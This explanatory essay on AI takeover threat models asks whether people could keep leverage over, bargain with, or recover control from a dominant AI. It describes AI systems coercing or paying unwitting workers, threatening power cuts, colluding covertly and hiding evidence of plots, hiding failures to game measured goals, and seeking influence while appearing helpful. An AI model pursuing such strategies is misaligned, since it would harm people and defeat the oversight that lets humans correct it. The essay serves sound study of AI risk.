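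In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, several experts doubted Amodei's prediction. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, pointed out that the internet consists of many connected networks. Their millions of routers come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems, so no single switch or flaw would give an attacker control of them all. The internet's designers also meant it to keep working after losing any part.

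This variety makes a simple attack much less effective. Suppose an AI finds a flaw in equipment that makes up 10% of the network. It would need to find more flaws to reach the other 90%. A human team might give up at that point, but an AI with thousands of copies could look for many flaws at once. People trying to recover control may also find it hard to clear an AI that has spread through a network built to survive the loss of any part.

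John Thickstun of Cornell University said that an AI would need a huge amount of computing power for a large takeover. The advanced chips that provide it are scarce and subject to export controls, and he thinks AI agents would need human help to get much more computing power. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas said that criminals face the same limit, and that the danger will come when they have enough dedicated computers for long enough.

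These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could quickly seize everything, but they do not rule out smaller gains. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS that an attack could be a disaster without reaching the whole internet, and Gary Marcus, another sceptic, said that agents might cut off a region by hacking a power station. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of technology, compared AI agents to an invasive species that could displace what was there before.

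An AI might therefore be able to hurt people long before it could operate without them. If people threatened to stop working, an AI that could cut the electricity to homes while keeping its own data centres running could threaten to do so. The outcome would depend partly on which side could hold out longer.

### How an AI could get people to work for it

The simplest reply to the argument from dependence is that an AI could hire people. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI might steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and pay workers who didn't know what they were helping. The AI might also persuade people that its cause was good. Cotra accepts that an AI could manipulate or coerce people into building what it needed, and thinks AI could plausibly keep firm control of the world while people still did essential physical work.

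Slave owners depended on enslaved people's labor for nearly everything their estates produced, yet held power over them for centuries. Being necessary gives workers leverage only if enough of them can jointly refuse to work and survive the consequences.

AI could also make individual workers easier to replace. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a period in which AI directs human labour. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI could monitor their work and give them instructions. Better individual work might double output, better-run firms might triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones might double it again. Multiplied together, these gains come to twelvefold, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about ten. The forum version suggests that output could rise this much within a few years. This increase would not require the advances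 in machinery that robots need.

People would have less power to bargain with a dominant AI if it could guide unskilled workers through skilled jobs. Today, an electrician with rare skills could shut down something important by refusing to repair it. If anyone with steady hands could do the repair by following instructions through an earpiece, the AI could replace the electrician with someone more willing.

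Cotra asks whether an AI population might survive with about a thousand unskilled people directed in this way, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would need far more people, probably tens of millions, because the jobs are far apart. When a robot gets stuck, somebody has to climb a telephone pole, crawl under a building or visit a particular mine in Chile.

An AI could guard a thousand workers closely or give them very comfortable lives. Tens of millions would be harder to watch and have more chances to slow down or sabotage the work. But 30 million people is only about 0.5% of the world's working-age population. If the AI controlled most people's incomes, it might recruit that many volunteers without threatening anyone.

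### How robots could spread before any conflict

AI might not need to force people to build its robots, because people would have their own reasons to build them. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. It would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, so few factory owners would turn it down. Binder also expects that if one country banned such robots, another would allow them and soon become much richer.

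Cotra similarly expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate their own work. *Takeover Not Required*, from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky helped found, argues that an AI may not need to seize critical infrastructure, because people might connect AI to it themselves. In *AI 2027*, governments willingly set aside land for the robot factories that later make humans unnecessary.

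In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh criticises that scenario for treating the physical world too much like a computer that a clever program can hack. Kaveh points out that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that preparations for a worldwide attack would be very hard to hide. These are strong objections to scenarios in which an AI must build everything quickly and in secret, but they are weaker if people spend ten years moving the material themselves because they want what the factories produce.

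Openness would also carry risks for the AI. A contributor to the online discussion *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that an AI-controlled country would be most vulnerable to outside attack while building its robots. But other countries would have to recognise the danger in time, and a hostile AI's robot factory might look exactly like an ordinary one, or even belong to an ordinary company.

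Binder considers an economy in which robots can do nearly every job. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers who had lost the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He uses this to show that a few tasks that robots couldn't do would hardly slow growth. But even one such task might give people leverage over a dominant AI, because if nobody did it, everything that depended on it could stop, however small its share of the economy.

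### How long the leverage might last

A simple calculation shows how quickly people could lose this leverage. Suppose that an AI needs a certain number of capable robots before it can do without human workers, and that the number of robots doubles at a steady rate. Then

years = doubling time × log₂(robots needed ÷ robots at the start).

The logarithm counts how many times the number of robots must double. Growing from 1 million to 1 billion is a thousandfold increase, which takes about 10 doublings. People would therefore have leverage for about 10 years if the number doubled every year, or about 2.5 years if it doubled every three months.

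This is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows how many robots an AI would need. The answer depends only weakly on that number. If 100 million robots were enough, the AI would need about 3.3 fewer doublings. The doubling time matters much more, and published figures for it vary widely.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | Most recent doubling of the world's robots, according to Davidson and Hadshar | 60 years |
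| 2 years | Past growth of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, according to Davidson and Hadshar | 20 years |
| 1 year | Estimates for fully automated industry by Davidson and Hadshar and by Binder | 10 years |
| 3 months | Illustration only | 2.5 years |
| 1 week | Within Davidson and Hadshar's "days or weeks" for the fastest growth possible | 10 weeks |

Only the six-year and two-year figures describe growth that has already happened. Davidson and Hadshar reach the one-year figure partly by comparing what American factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and machines. From that ratio they estimate a doubling time of about two years, which they shorten because AI might run the factories better. They call their work a rough research note, and at one point give the initial doubling time as a few years.

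Binder uses US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. The estimate covers all physical output, of which robots are a small part, and assumes that AI can already do any physical job through robots, which Lee doubts. During the transition, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and another two to double again. An AI short of power could not use all the robots it could build.

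The weekly figure, which no existing factory comes close to matching, is based on biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as an upper limit on how fast any complex machine might reproduce. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss weekly doubling, and the limits that natural resources might set, in their podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*

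Growth might also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If it took three doublings, the middle of that range, and growth started at one doubling a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, the next three nine months, and the tenth about six weeks. All ten would take about 5.4 years, instead of 10 at a constant rate.

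Breakdowns, by contrast, would slow the growth in the number of robots. Suppose that 1 million robots build another million in a year, but half a million wear out in the same period. The total grows by only 50% a year, and reaching 1 billion takes about 17 years. The elbow motor problems Lee worries about could therefore give people several more years of leverage, even if the factories worked perfectly.

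Starting from 1 million robots is generous by today's numbers. Davidson and Hadshar cite an industry count of about 4 million robots in factories, but most of these do a narrow range of jobs and couldn't climb a telephone pole. Humanoid robots are closer to what an AI would need. They found that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025. Starting from 100,000, an AI would need about 13 doublings to reach 1 billion. Cotra puts current humanoid production at thousands or tens of thousands a year, and agrees with Lee that these robots aren't yet very useful. Binder thinks that once AI can do the cognitive work humans do, production could rise to tens of millions of robots within a few years.

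The calculation also assumes that the takeover happens when there are still few robots. If people had already built 500 million for their own purposes, the AI would need only one more doubling. If it waited until then to take over, people would have leverage for a year if the number of robots doubled annually, or for three months at the faster rate. People who began to organise only after the takeover might not be ready before that leverage ran out.

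People might not know when AI had stopped depending on them. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are everywhere, and nobody can tell whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. A strike during that period might stop the machines or achieve nothing. The AI might not know which, and if it got rid of people too early, it could break down for lack of a skill that nobody had recorded. That risk would give it a reason to keep skilled people alive and cooperative, even when its robots could do almost everything.

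## The case for making terms with AI, or finding allies among AIs

An AI unsure whether it still needed people would have a reason to bargain with them. People might also want to bargain if they expected to lose a fight. A deal would probably not restore full human control, but it might leave people a say over some things. If the AIs disagreed with one another, people might get help from some of them against the rest.

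Nobody has negotiated with a dominant AI, so the evidence consists of simple mathematical models, research on human wars and a few comparisons with history. Most of the models assume an AI about as powerful as humanity, and their results become less reassuring as the AI gets stronger.

### Why both sides might prefer a deal

War destroys things that both sides want. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why, if a settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting, they ever fight. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies Fearon's model to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours.

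Suppose that an AI and humanity must divide something they both want, such as the world's land, energy and computers. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability *p*. Fighting costs the AI *a* and humanity *h*, measured as shares of what is at stake. On average, war is worth *p* − *a* to the AI and 1 − *p* − *h* to humanity. The AI will therefore refuse any share below *p* − *a*, and people will fight before they let it have more than *p* + *h*. Both sides prefer any AI share between

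*p* − *a* and *p* + *h*

to a war. For example, if *p* = 0.9, *a* = 0.05 and *h* = 0.1, the AI's share lies between 85% and 100%, and humans keep between 0 and 15%.

The largest share that people can hold out for is 1 − *p* + *a*, where *p* is the AI's chance of winning a war and *a* is the share it would lose by fighting. As the AI becomes certain to win, this approaches *a*, and people's own losses from fighting don't increase it. Goldstein uses a slightly different version, in which war destroys a fixed fraction of everything, whoever wins. If that fraction is 20%, even an AI that was certain to win would get only 80% by fighting, so people could hold out for up to 20%.

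If an AI still depends on human workers, *a* includes the loss of those workers. A war that killed the technicians in its chip factories might set the AI back by years, and it would concede a lot to avoid that. As robots replaced the technicians, *a* would fall, and people could demand less.

A share of resources also differs from a share of control. People who received 5% of the world's energy might live very well but decide nothing outside their own homes. They would have partial agency only if their share included something they could govern and defend.

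### Why deals might fail

To reach a deal, the two sides must roughly agree on each side's chance of winning. In the example above, suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 90% but people put it at 50%. The AI still refuses anything below 85%, while people now offer at most 60%, so no deal is possible. This happens whenever the AI's estimate exceeds people's estimate by more than *a* + *h*, which here is 15 percentage points.

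Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely with AI. Countries that go to war have often fought before, but people and AIs would have no earlier wars to learn from. Scores on multiple-choice tests are little help in predicting who would win a battle, and biological weapons that terrify people would do nothing to software. AIs might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Many people may keep thinking of AI as a docile tool and see no reason to negotiate because they are certain they would win.

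Either side might also bluff. Before a takeover, an AI would have to show its strength to get good terms, but that could prompt people to switch it off. After a takeover, its strength would be obvious, but both sides might be unsure how much it still needed human workers. They might then misjudge *a*, the number that people's share depends on.

Even opponents who agree about the odds may fight if the odds are about to change. Suppose that people have a 70% chance of winning now, but the AI will have a 90% chance next year. If the damage people suffer in fighting equals 10% of what is at stake, war now is worth 60% to them. If they wait, the most they can get next year is 15%. Even if the AI gave them everything this year, and the two years mattered equally, they would average only 57.5%, so they would do better to attack now. The AI could promise never to reopen the deal, but nobody could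 enforce that promise once it was stronger.

The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a later example of the same fear. He expects AI to gain power faster than any country has, because developers can improve it predictably by adding data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may speed up its own development. Fearon later argued that bargaining can still prevent war when power shifts gradually, which makes sudden jumps in power more dangerous.

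Some deals would themselves change the balance of power, for example by weakening an AI that accepts an off switch or strengthening one that people allow to improve itself. A compromise makes the change smaller but does not remove it, so each side has reason to fear what the other will demand next.

Goldstein's third problem is that people and AIs may find no obvious limits to set on a war between them. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people who have to choose the same positive number without talking tend to choose 1. He thought armies limit wars in a similar way, by stopping at coastlines, sparing civilians or avoiding nuclear weapons. These limits work partly because each side can retaliate in kind if the other breaks them. An AI may have no civilians, cities or homeland, and its data centres may be in human cities.

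Goldstein illustrates the danger with a simple game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. A peace treaty would have a similar problem, because an AI that is allowed to run the power grid could begin to run the government as well, and this would be much harder to detect than an army crossing a river.

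### What might make a deal easier

Goldstein suggests remedies for all three problems. To reduce disagreement about who would win, people could test AI systems for military abilities, study their inner workings, and run war games. To prevent sudden shifts in power, they could limit how fast AI improves and stop AI systems from improving one another. To create clearer limits, they could keep civilian and military AI separate, or give AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal for published "price lists", which could name, for each human city, a computing centre that people would destroy if AIs destroyed that city.

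Nearly all of these proposals require people to still be in charge when they carry them out. A dominant AI would be unlikely to accept a speed limit on its own development. A separate territory for AIs would give people something to threaten, but it could also serve as the headquarters that Karnofsky expected AIs to seek before a takeover.

Goldstein also proposes bringing AIs into democratic politics, because democracies almost never go to war with one another. That pattern comes from human countries, whose citizens cannot copy themselves. If every copy of an AI had a vote, AIs could soon outnumber human voters and take control legally.

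### Giving AIs legal rights

Another of Goldstein's remedies is trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), he and Peter Salib, a law professor, propose giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, rights that companies already have. The proposal doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious, since its purpose is to protect people.

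Under current law an AI is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at any time. An AI with different goals therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to act before it does. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening the AI with punishment would hardly help, because it already expects people to delete it.

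People could promise not to delete AIs, but keeping that promise would take money and computing power, so the AIs might not believe it. The two sides could also sign a contract not to fight, but if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on small, ordinary deals. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked, and sue if it didn't get the time. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful surprise attack.

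Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more deals. That is true only if both sides expect trade to last. If there is a chance *c* that trade ends for good after each deal, the deals are worth 3 ÷ *c* in total on average, which exceeds 5,000 only if *c* is below 0.06%. Above that, no number of planned deals is enough. The payoffs are only illustrative, but rights would make peace attractive only to an AI that trusted people to keep respecting them. Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that a side that expects an attack would still do better to attack.

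Proponents of making terms with AI cite research that links trade with peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. These findings may not apply to dominant AI, because they concern people, who usually still have something to sell one another.

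Because of what economists call comparative advantage, humans might have something to sell to AIs even if AIs were better at every job. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour designing chips and could inspect a server farm in an hour, while a person would need ten hours. The AI gains by paying the person any amount below $1,000 to do the inspection.

However, the argument fails if the AI can cheaply make another worker. Suppose it can run a second copy of itself, with a robot body, for $50 an hour, and the copy does in one hour what takes the person ten. The AI will then pay the person no more than $5 an hour, which might not be enough to afford food. Salib and Goldstein concede that human labour could lose its value, or that an AI might want the energy that keeps people alive, and that in either case legal rights for AIs would no longer protect anyone. They reply that energy might be less scarce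 for a more powerful AI, because it could build fusion reactors.

### Whether a much stronger AI would keep its word

People usually keep promises to those who can sue them, refuse to deal with them again, or fight back. A dominant AI might fear none of these. Goldstein accepts that his model does not apply when one side is vastly stronger, which he compares to people stepping on anthills. Salib and Goldstein also accept that rights would make no difference if the first AIs to qualify for them could already defeat humanity with little loss to themselves.

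But Salib and Goldstein argue that such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, able to win with almost no risk and before people could wreck the factories and power stations it wanted. People could therefore protect themselves by making victory riskier or less rewarding. Even an off switch that worked only some of the time would help. So might a "dead hand", an automatic system that destroyed the world's most advanced chip production if people lost. They think people could manage without the newest chips more easily than an AI could.

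In Fearon's model, a device like this raises *a*. If losing the chip factories would be as bad for the AI as losing 10% of what is at stake, and the device had an even chance of working, it would add about five percentage points to the most that people could hold out for. But the device would deter the AI only if the AI knew about it, and that knowledge would help the AI find and disable it. A false alarm could also destroy the factories in peacetime. And if the AI eventually built chip factories that the device could not reach, the threat would no longer deter it.

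Salib and Goldstein's other reply is that AIs with property have something to lose. Courts could fine them for improving themselves without supervision, or for buying weapons or political influence. The threat of fines might stop an AI from becoming dominant, but it would not restrain one that already was, because that AI would control whoever enforced the courts' orders.

The same rights could also help an AI become dominant, because it could spend its earnings on making itself more powerful. Salib and Goldstein describe a scenario in which an AI that people at first have some chance of defeating trades peacefully until it is so strong that they can't threaten it and it doesn't need their work, and then attacks. They think the benefits outweigh this risk, mainly because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway. Their proposal looks much less attractive if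 such an AI would probably stay peaceful or would be easy to defeat.

An AI might also keep its word because doing so would require very little of it, which is the same reason Greenblatt gives for thinking it might spare people. But people couldn't enforce the arrangement if the AI changed its mind.

### Whether the AIs would stay united

These models treat AIs as a single player. Salib and Goldstein defend this by pointing out that copies with the same goals will act much like one decision-maker if they can coordinate. If the AIs had different goals, people might be able to make terms with some of them against others.

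AIs might unite partly because a company can run millions of copies of one model. These copies start with the same training and much the same values, which makes them more alike than the soldiers in any human army, and an update can change them all at once. AIs might also learn to communicate without their owners noticing, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted together. Even AIs from different companies might cooperate if they all wanted more power than people would allow them. They could agree to divide the world, as the American and Chinese AIs effectively do in *AI 2027*.

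A large group of AIs plotting against humans would face many of the same difficulties as human plotters. They would have to find one another, keep the plan secret and agree on how to share what they won. An AI that expected a poor share could warn people and ask for a reward. People might make more credible offers than the plotters, because they have courts and a record of honouring contracts. Human revolutionaries have often turned on one another after winning, and AI plotters would also have reason to doubt one another's promises, since they would all be breaking the law and deceiving their owners.

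The number of AIs matters less here than how different they are. If fifty AIs know about a plot, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that none of them informs is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08,

or about 8%. But fifty copies of one model would not decide independently, since whatever persuaded one to keep quiet would probably persuade the rest. If the fifty were copies of only five different models, and each model had a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the plot would stay secret about 77% of the time. This supports another of Goldstein's suggestions, which is to build AIs with many different designs so that they find it harder to act together.

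People would also have to recognise which AI informers were honest. If rival AIs accused one another of plotting and supported their accusations with technical arguments that no human could follow, people might back the wrong one. Evidence that people could easily understand would help, such as a record of one AI trying to copy itself to an outside server, but an AI that understood this would prefer plots that left no such evidence.

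Such offers would also be hard to make. A company could give an informer money or computing time, but only a government could give it legal rights, and an AI might want protection that would last even if the government changed its mind. The AIs plotting a takeover, by contrast, could avoid relying on promises if each kept some weapons or factories of its own, so that none could safely cheat the others afterward.

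Goldstein does not think AIs would need a government to fight people, but he describes how they might build one. They could begin by going on strike at companies that use them. Later they might pool money for research, hold votes, set up a police force to protect one another, and collect taxes to pay for it. People would have many chances to notice this happening and to win over the AIs that disliked paying taxes. A group of near-identical copies could skip most of these steps, because its members would have fewer disagreements to resolve.

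People would have less to offer after a takeover. They could still provide labour, hiding places or knowledge of local equipment, and if two AIs were evenly matched, even a little help might decide the contest. But the winner would be as strong as the AI it had replaced, and people would have no better way to make it keep its side of the bargain. They might do better if neither AI won, since both would still need their help. Truces and rivalries between machines in fiction often leave people in that position, safe only while the balance lasts.

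### Slave soldiers who took power

The Mamluks of Egypt show how rulers can quarrel constantly without losing power to the people they rule. Medieval sultans bought boys from abroad, many of them Kipchaks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and trained them as cavalry. The sultans expected the soldiers to be loyal because the soldiers had no family or allies in Egypt. In 1250, the Mamluks killed the sultan and took over the country. They had been the best part of his army, so he had little left to stop them with.

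Mamluk rule in Egypt survived the Black Death and lasted until the Ottoman Empire conquered the country in 1517. Peter Turchin, who studies why states rise and collapse, attributes the regime's stability to how it recruited. The sons of Mamluks could not become Mamluks, so the number of people competing for power depended on how many slaves the regime bought. As a result, the regime never had a growing number of heirs without positions, which Turchin regards as a common cause of revolt.

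The Mamluks, however, were divided. Those who had trained under the same master tended to support one another and fight rival groups, and they murdered or deposed many of their own sultans. Ordinary Egyptians sometimes took sides, but the next ruler was nearly always another Mamluk. If AIs from one company stuck together and fought AIs from another, people might help decide which AIs ruled without ever regaining power themselves.

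A dominant AI could be more secure than the Mamluks in several ways. The Mamluks needed Egyptian farmers to feed them and Egyptian judges and clerks to run the country, which gave some of their subjects a measure of influence. A self-sufficient AI would not need such people. The Mamluks also relied on foreign traders for new recruits, whereas an AI could copy itself. An AI that ruled the whole world would also face no outside power like the Ottoman Empire, which conquered the Mamluks.

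The Mamluks' quarrels are an uncertain guide to how AIs would behave. Shared training did not stop the Mamluks from fighting one another, which is some reason to doubt that it would keep AIs united. But each ambitious Mamluk wanted to be sultan himself, and copies of an AI might not care which of them ruled.

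## Recovering control when it was given away gradually

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual disempowerment as a loss of control with no single AI system behind it and no single defining event. Egyptians, by contrast, could tell when the Mamluk soldiers took power, because the soldiers had killed the sultan.

A resistance would have no enemy to attack. The AI systems might be doing what their owners asked, and those owners might be companies and governments that people relied on. To recover control, people would have to take work and authority back from systems that were working fairly well for them. No society has gone through this, so the evidence consists of economic reasoning, historical comparisons and a few small studies of people who use AI.

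### Why institutions serve people now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also without trying, because hardly anything gets made, taught or enforced unless people do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than voting and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

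In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Workers spend their wages on things they want, so companies make those things. If AI did the work, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people wanted. Competition would push firms to rely on AI, since a company whose managers checked every decision might lose business to one that let AI decide. People would also stop learning trades they expected AI to take over, which would give employers another reason to automate.

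Culture also depends on people, because ideas and customs have needed people to believe them and pass them on. This has limited harmful ideas, since a movement that ruins its followers tends to run out of them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and even read most of what circulated, a harmful idea could keep spreading without that limit. People might not notice, because their own art and customs could be flourishing. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, where many artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, although their cultures have little influence within modern states.

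Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that taxes on AI companies could have the same effect elsewhere, and that automated police would make rulers safer from mutiny.

Attempts to protect people in one part of society can leave them weaker in another. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and, to make up for this, the government taxes AI companies to give everybody an income. People can then pay their rent, but they rely on the government for money, and the government no longer needs their taxes. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

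The mechanism is plausible, but its strength depends on how completely AI replaces people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. If progress stopped when AI could do half of all jobs, employers and governments would still need people for the other half, so people would keep much of their unintended influence.

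### How dependence could feed itself

Paul Christiano described a similar process earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that AI trained by trial and error would be best at goals that people can easily measure. For example, a police force can measure reported crimes more easily than safety. At first, AI might reduce reports by preventing crime, but later it might do so by hiding failures and discouraging complaints. People would correct the measure for a while, but eventually the corrections would become too complicated for them, and they would hand that job to AI as well.

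Christiano also worried that some AI systems would seek influence for its own sake and behave helpfully as long as that helped them gain it. A war or a cyberattack might then make many automated systems fail together, when people could no longer run things without them. Or military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happened. Even a gradual handover could therefore leave people facing hostile AI when they were least able to fight it.

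*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why the handover might speed up. Once AI manages a supply chain faster than any person can follow, a company needs more AI to keep pace. People lose the skills to take over, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid. Armed forces cannot give up AI either, because an enemy that kept it would outmatch them.

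Hendrycks and colleagues call this entanglement irreversible, but they mainly show that reversing it would become very expensive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence alone does not meet that test. People depend completely on the power grid today, yet they can still change who runs it and what they charge.

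### Noticing the loss and agreeing that it is one

Rising incomes could hide how much bargaining power workers have lost. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. A worker might therefore earn more every year until shortly before employers stopped needing workers.

Individuals could lose control in a way that tests of the AI would miss. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI that can only give advice gains power as fast as its user stops questioning it. Suppose a mayor who follows an AI's advice checks every recommendation in January but only one in fifty by December. The software may be the same, but it now has far more power over the town. A test in January showing that no single answer could do much harm would not have revealed this.

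Even people who noticed the change might disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano expects that many would vaguely sense a problem but demand poorly aimed reforms. Experts would have good reason to doubt that there was a problem, because people would be getting richer and it might be unclear whether the AI systems' goals were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. He also points out that if people dealt well with small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them act.

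AI could also affect the opinions that any agreement would depend on. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching to the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and switching back to the chronological feed did not reverse the change. The experiment did not concern attitudes to AI, but it suggests that removing an influence does not always undo its effects. If a country switched off its AI news services, its people might still hold the opinions those services had encouraged.

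### The cost of going back

A country that took work back from AI would probably grow more slowly than countries that did not. Suppose that it grows by 2% a year while its rivals grow by 10%. After ten years, a rival that started at the same size would be

(1.10 ÷ 1.02)¹⁰ ≈ 2.1

times as large, and after twenty years about 4.5 times. Christiano expects that countries which slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily, which would discourage others from following them.

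Countries might avoid the military part of this penalty by acting together. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might insist that its enemies keep people in charge of their weapons, because fully autonomous weapons could be even more dangerous. But inspectors would find it hard to tell an officer who makes the decisions from one who approves whatever the AI proposes.

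People have reversed a harmful dependence before. Chin and colleagues give the example of CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists found that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer began to recover. But manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, so people kept their refrigerators. The replacement for AI would often be human labour, which might be slower and cost much more.

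Companies have also reversed course on a smaller scale. The payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. It handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for a person. According to Chin and colleagues, service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna's chief executive admitted the company had cut costs too far and promised to hire people again. He could change the policy because he had the authority to do so and plenty of people still knew how to do the work.

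### Whether anyone could still do the work

That supply of skilled people might not last. Suppose that a trade loses 10% of its skilled people every year, through retirement or changes of career, and trains no one. After ten years the share remaining is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or 35%, and after twenty years it is 12%.

The remaining experts could train others, but the fewer there were, the longer recovery would take. If the number of skilled people could double every three years, a trade that had fallen to 35% of its old size would need about four and a half years to recover, and one that had fallen to 12% would need about nine. If no experts were left, people would have to relearn the trade from manuals, old equipment and their own mistakes. Forster's characters in "The Machine Stops" are in roughly that position, whereas the rebels in *Player Piano* still have the skills and use them to mend the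 machines.

People who stay in a trade may also get worse at it. Chin and colleagues report experiments in which some participants worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant until the researchers removed it without warning. Those participants then solved 57% of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73% and gave up on fewer. Because the experiments measured a short-term effect on schoolroom tasks, and the participants might have recovered with a little practice, they are weak evidence about an engineer who has relied on AI for twenty years, though there is little reason to expect the engineer to do better.

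People would not need to take back every job to recover control. A country might leave AI to run its factories if enough people could check what the factories were doing, change their instructions and maintain supplies of food, water and electricity during a dispute. The 12% of power engineers who remained after twenty years might be able to keep power on for hospitals and water pumps, even if they could not run the whole grid. Recovery would depend heavily on whether the remaining experts worked in essential services.

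### Systems that can absorb a failure

Chin and colleagues conclude that people may be able to recover from a loss of control, but only if every relevant level of society has systems that can absorb failures, reset goals and rebuild. Suppose a government withdraws the AI that runs its country's payments. Shops need to accept cash or keep written accounts, banks need staff who can settle those accounts, and the finance ministry needs people who can write new rules. If shops cannot trade for two days, the government may have to restore the AI before anyone has built a replacement.

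They drew this conclusion from their general theory of control and did not test it on societies that had lost control. Read strictly, it may also require too much. If the ministry and the banks still worked, they could supply the shops with paper forms and train the shops' staff. But each missing level would add to the delay, and the country would need food and money in the meantime.

Relying on the same few suppliers would make failures harder to absorb. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied 88% of the market for businesses' access to language models in 2025. If one of them failed or withdrew its service, thousands of organisations could be in trouble on the same day and competing for the same human staff. But a government that wanted to change how AI behaved across the economy would have only a few companies to regulate, which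 might make a gradual, planned withdrawal easier.

### Whether people might prefer the bargain

Many people might be happy with this future. A family with a secure income and excellent medical care may not mind that AI plans the railways, and people already leave many decisions to surgeons and pilots. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could lose most of their influence and still live in great material comfort. They consider this an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends it had chosen, though someone who cares mainly about comfort might disagree.

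The case for the bargain is good as long as people can cancel it, as a patient can change surgeons or a parliament can change the rules for pilots. The case is much weaker if they can't, because the people who made the choice would also have made it for their grandchildren. The overall result may also be one that nobody chose. Each company that automated its accounts department did so to save money, without anyone deciding whether people should run the economy.

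The comfort might not last either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable even as entertainment became almost free. Owning property might not protect people. Their paper cites the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose power than that they would become poor.

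### Whether AI could strengthen human institutions

Kulveit and colleagues suggest building AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with AI-run institutions. A delegate might explain a 2,000-page bill to a voter or negotiate for a group of tenants. AI could also teach the skills a country would need to take work back, which would shorten the nine years in the earlier example.

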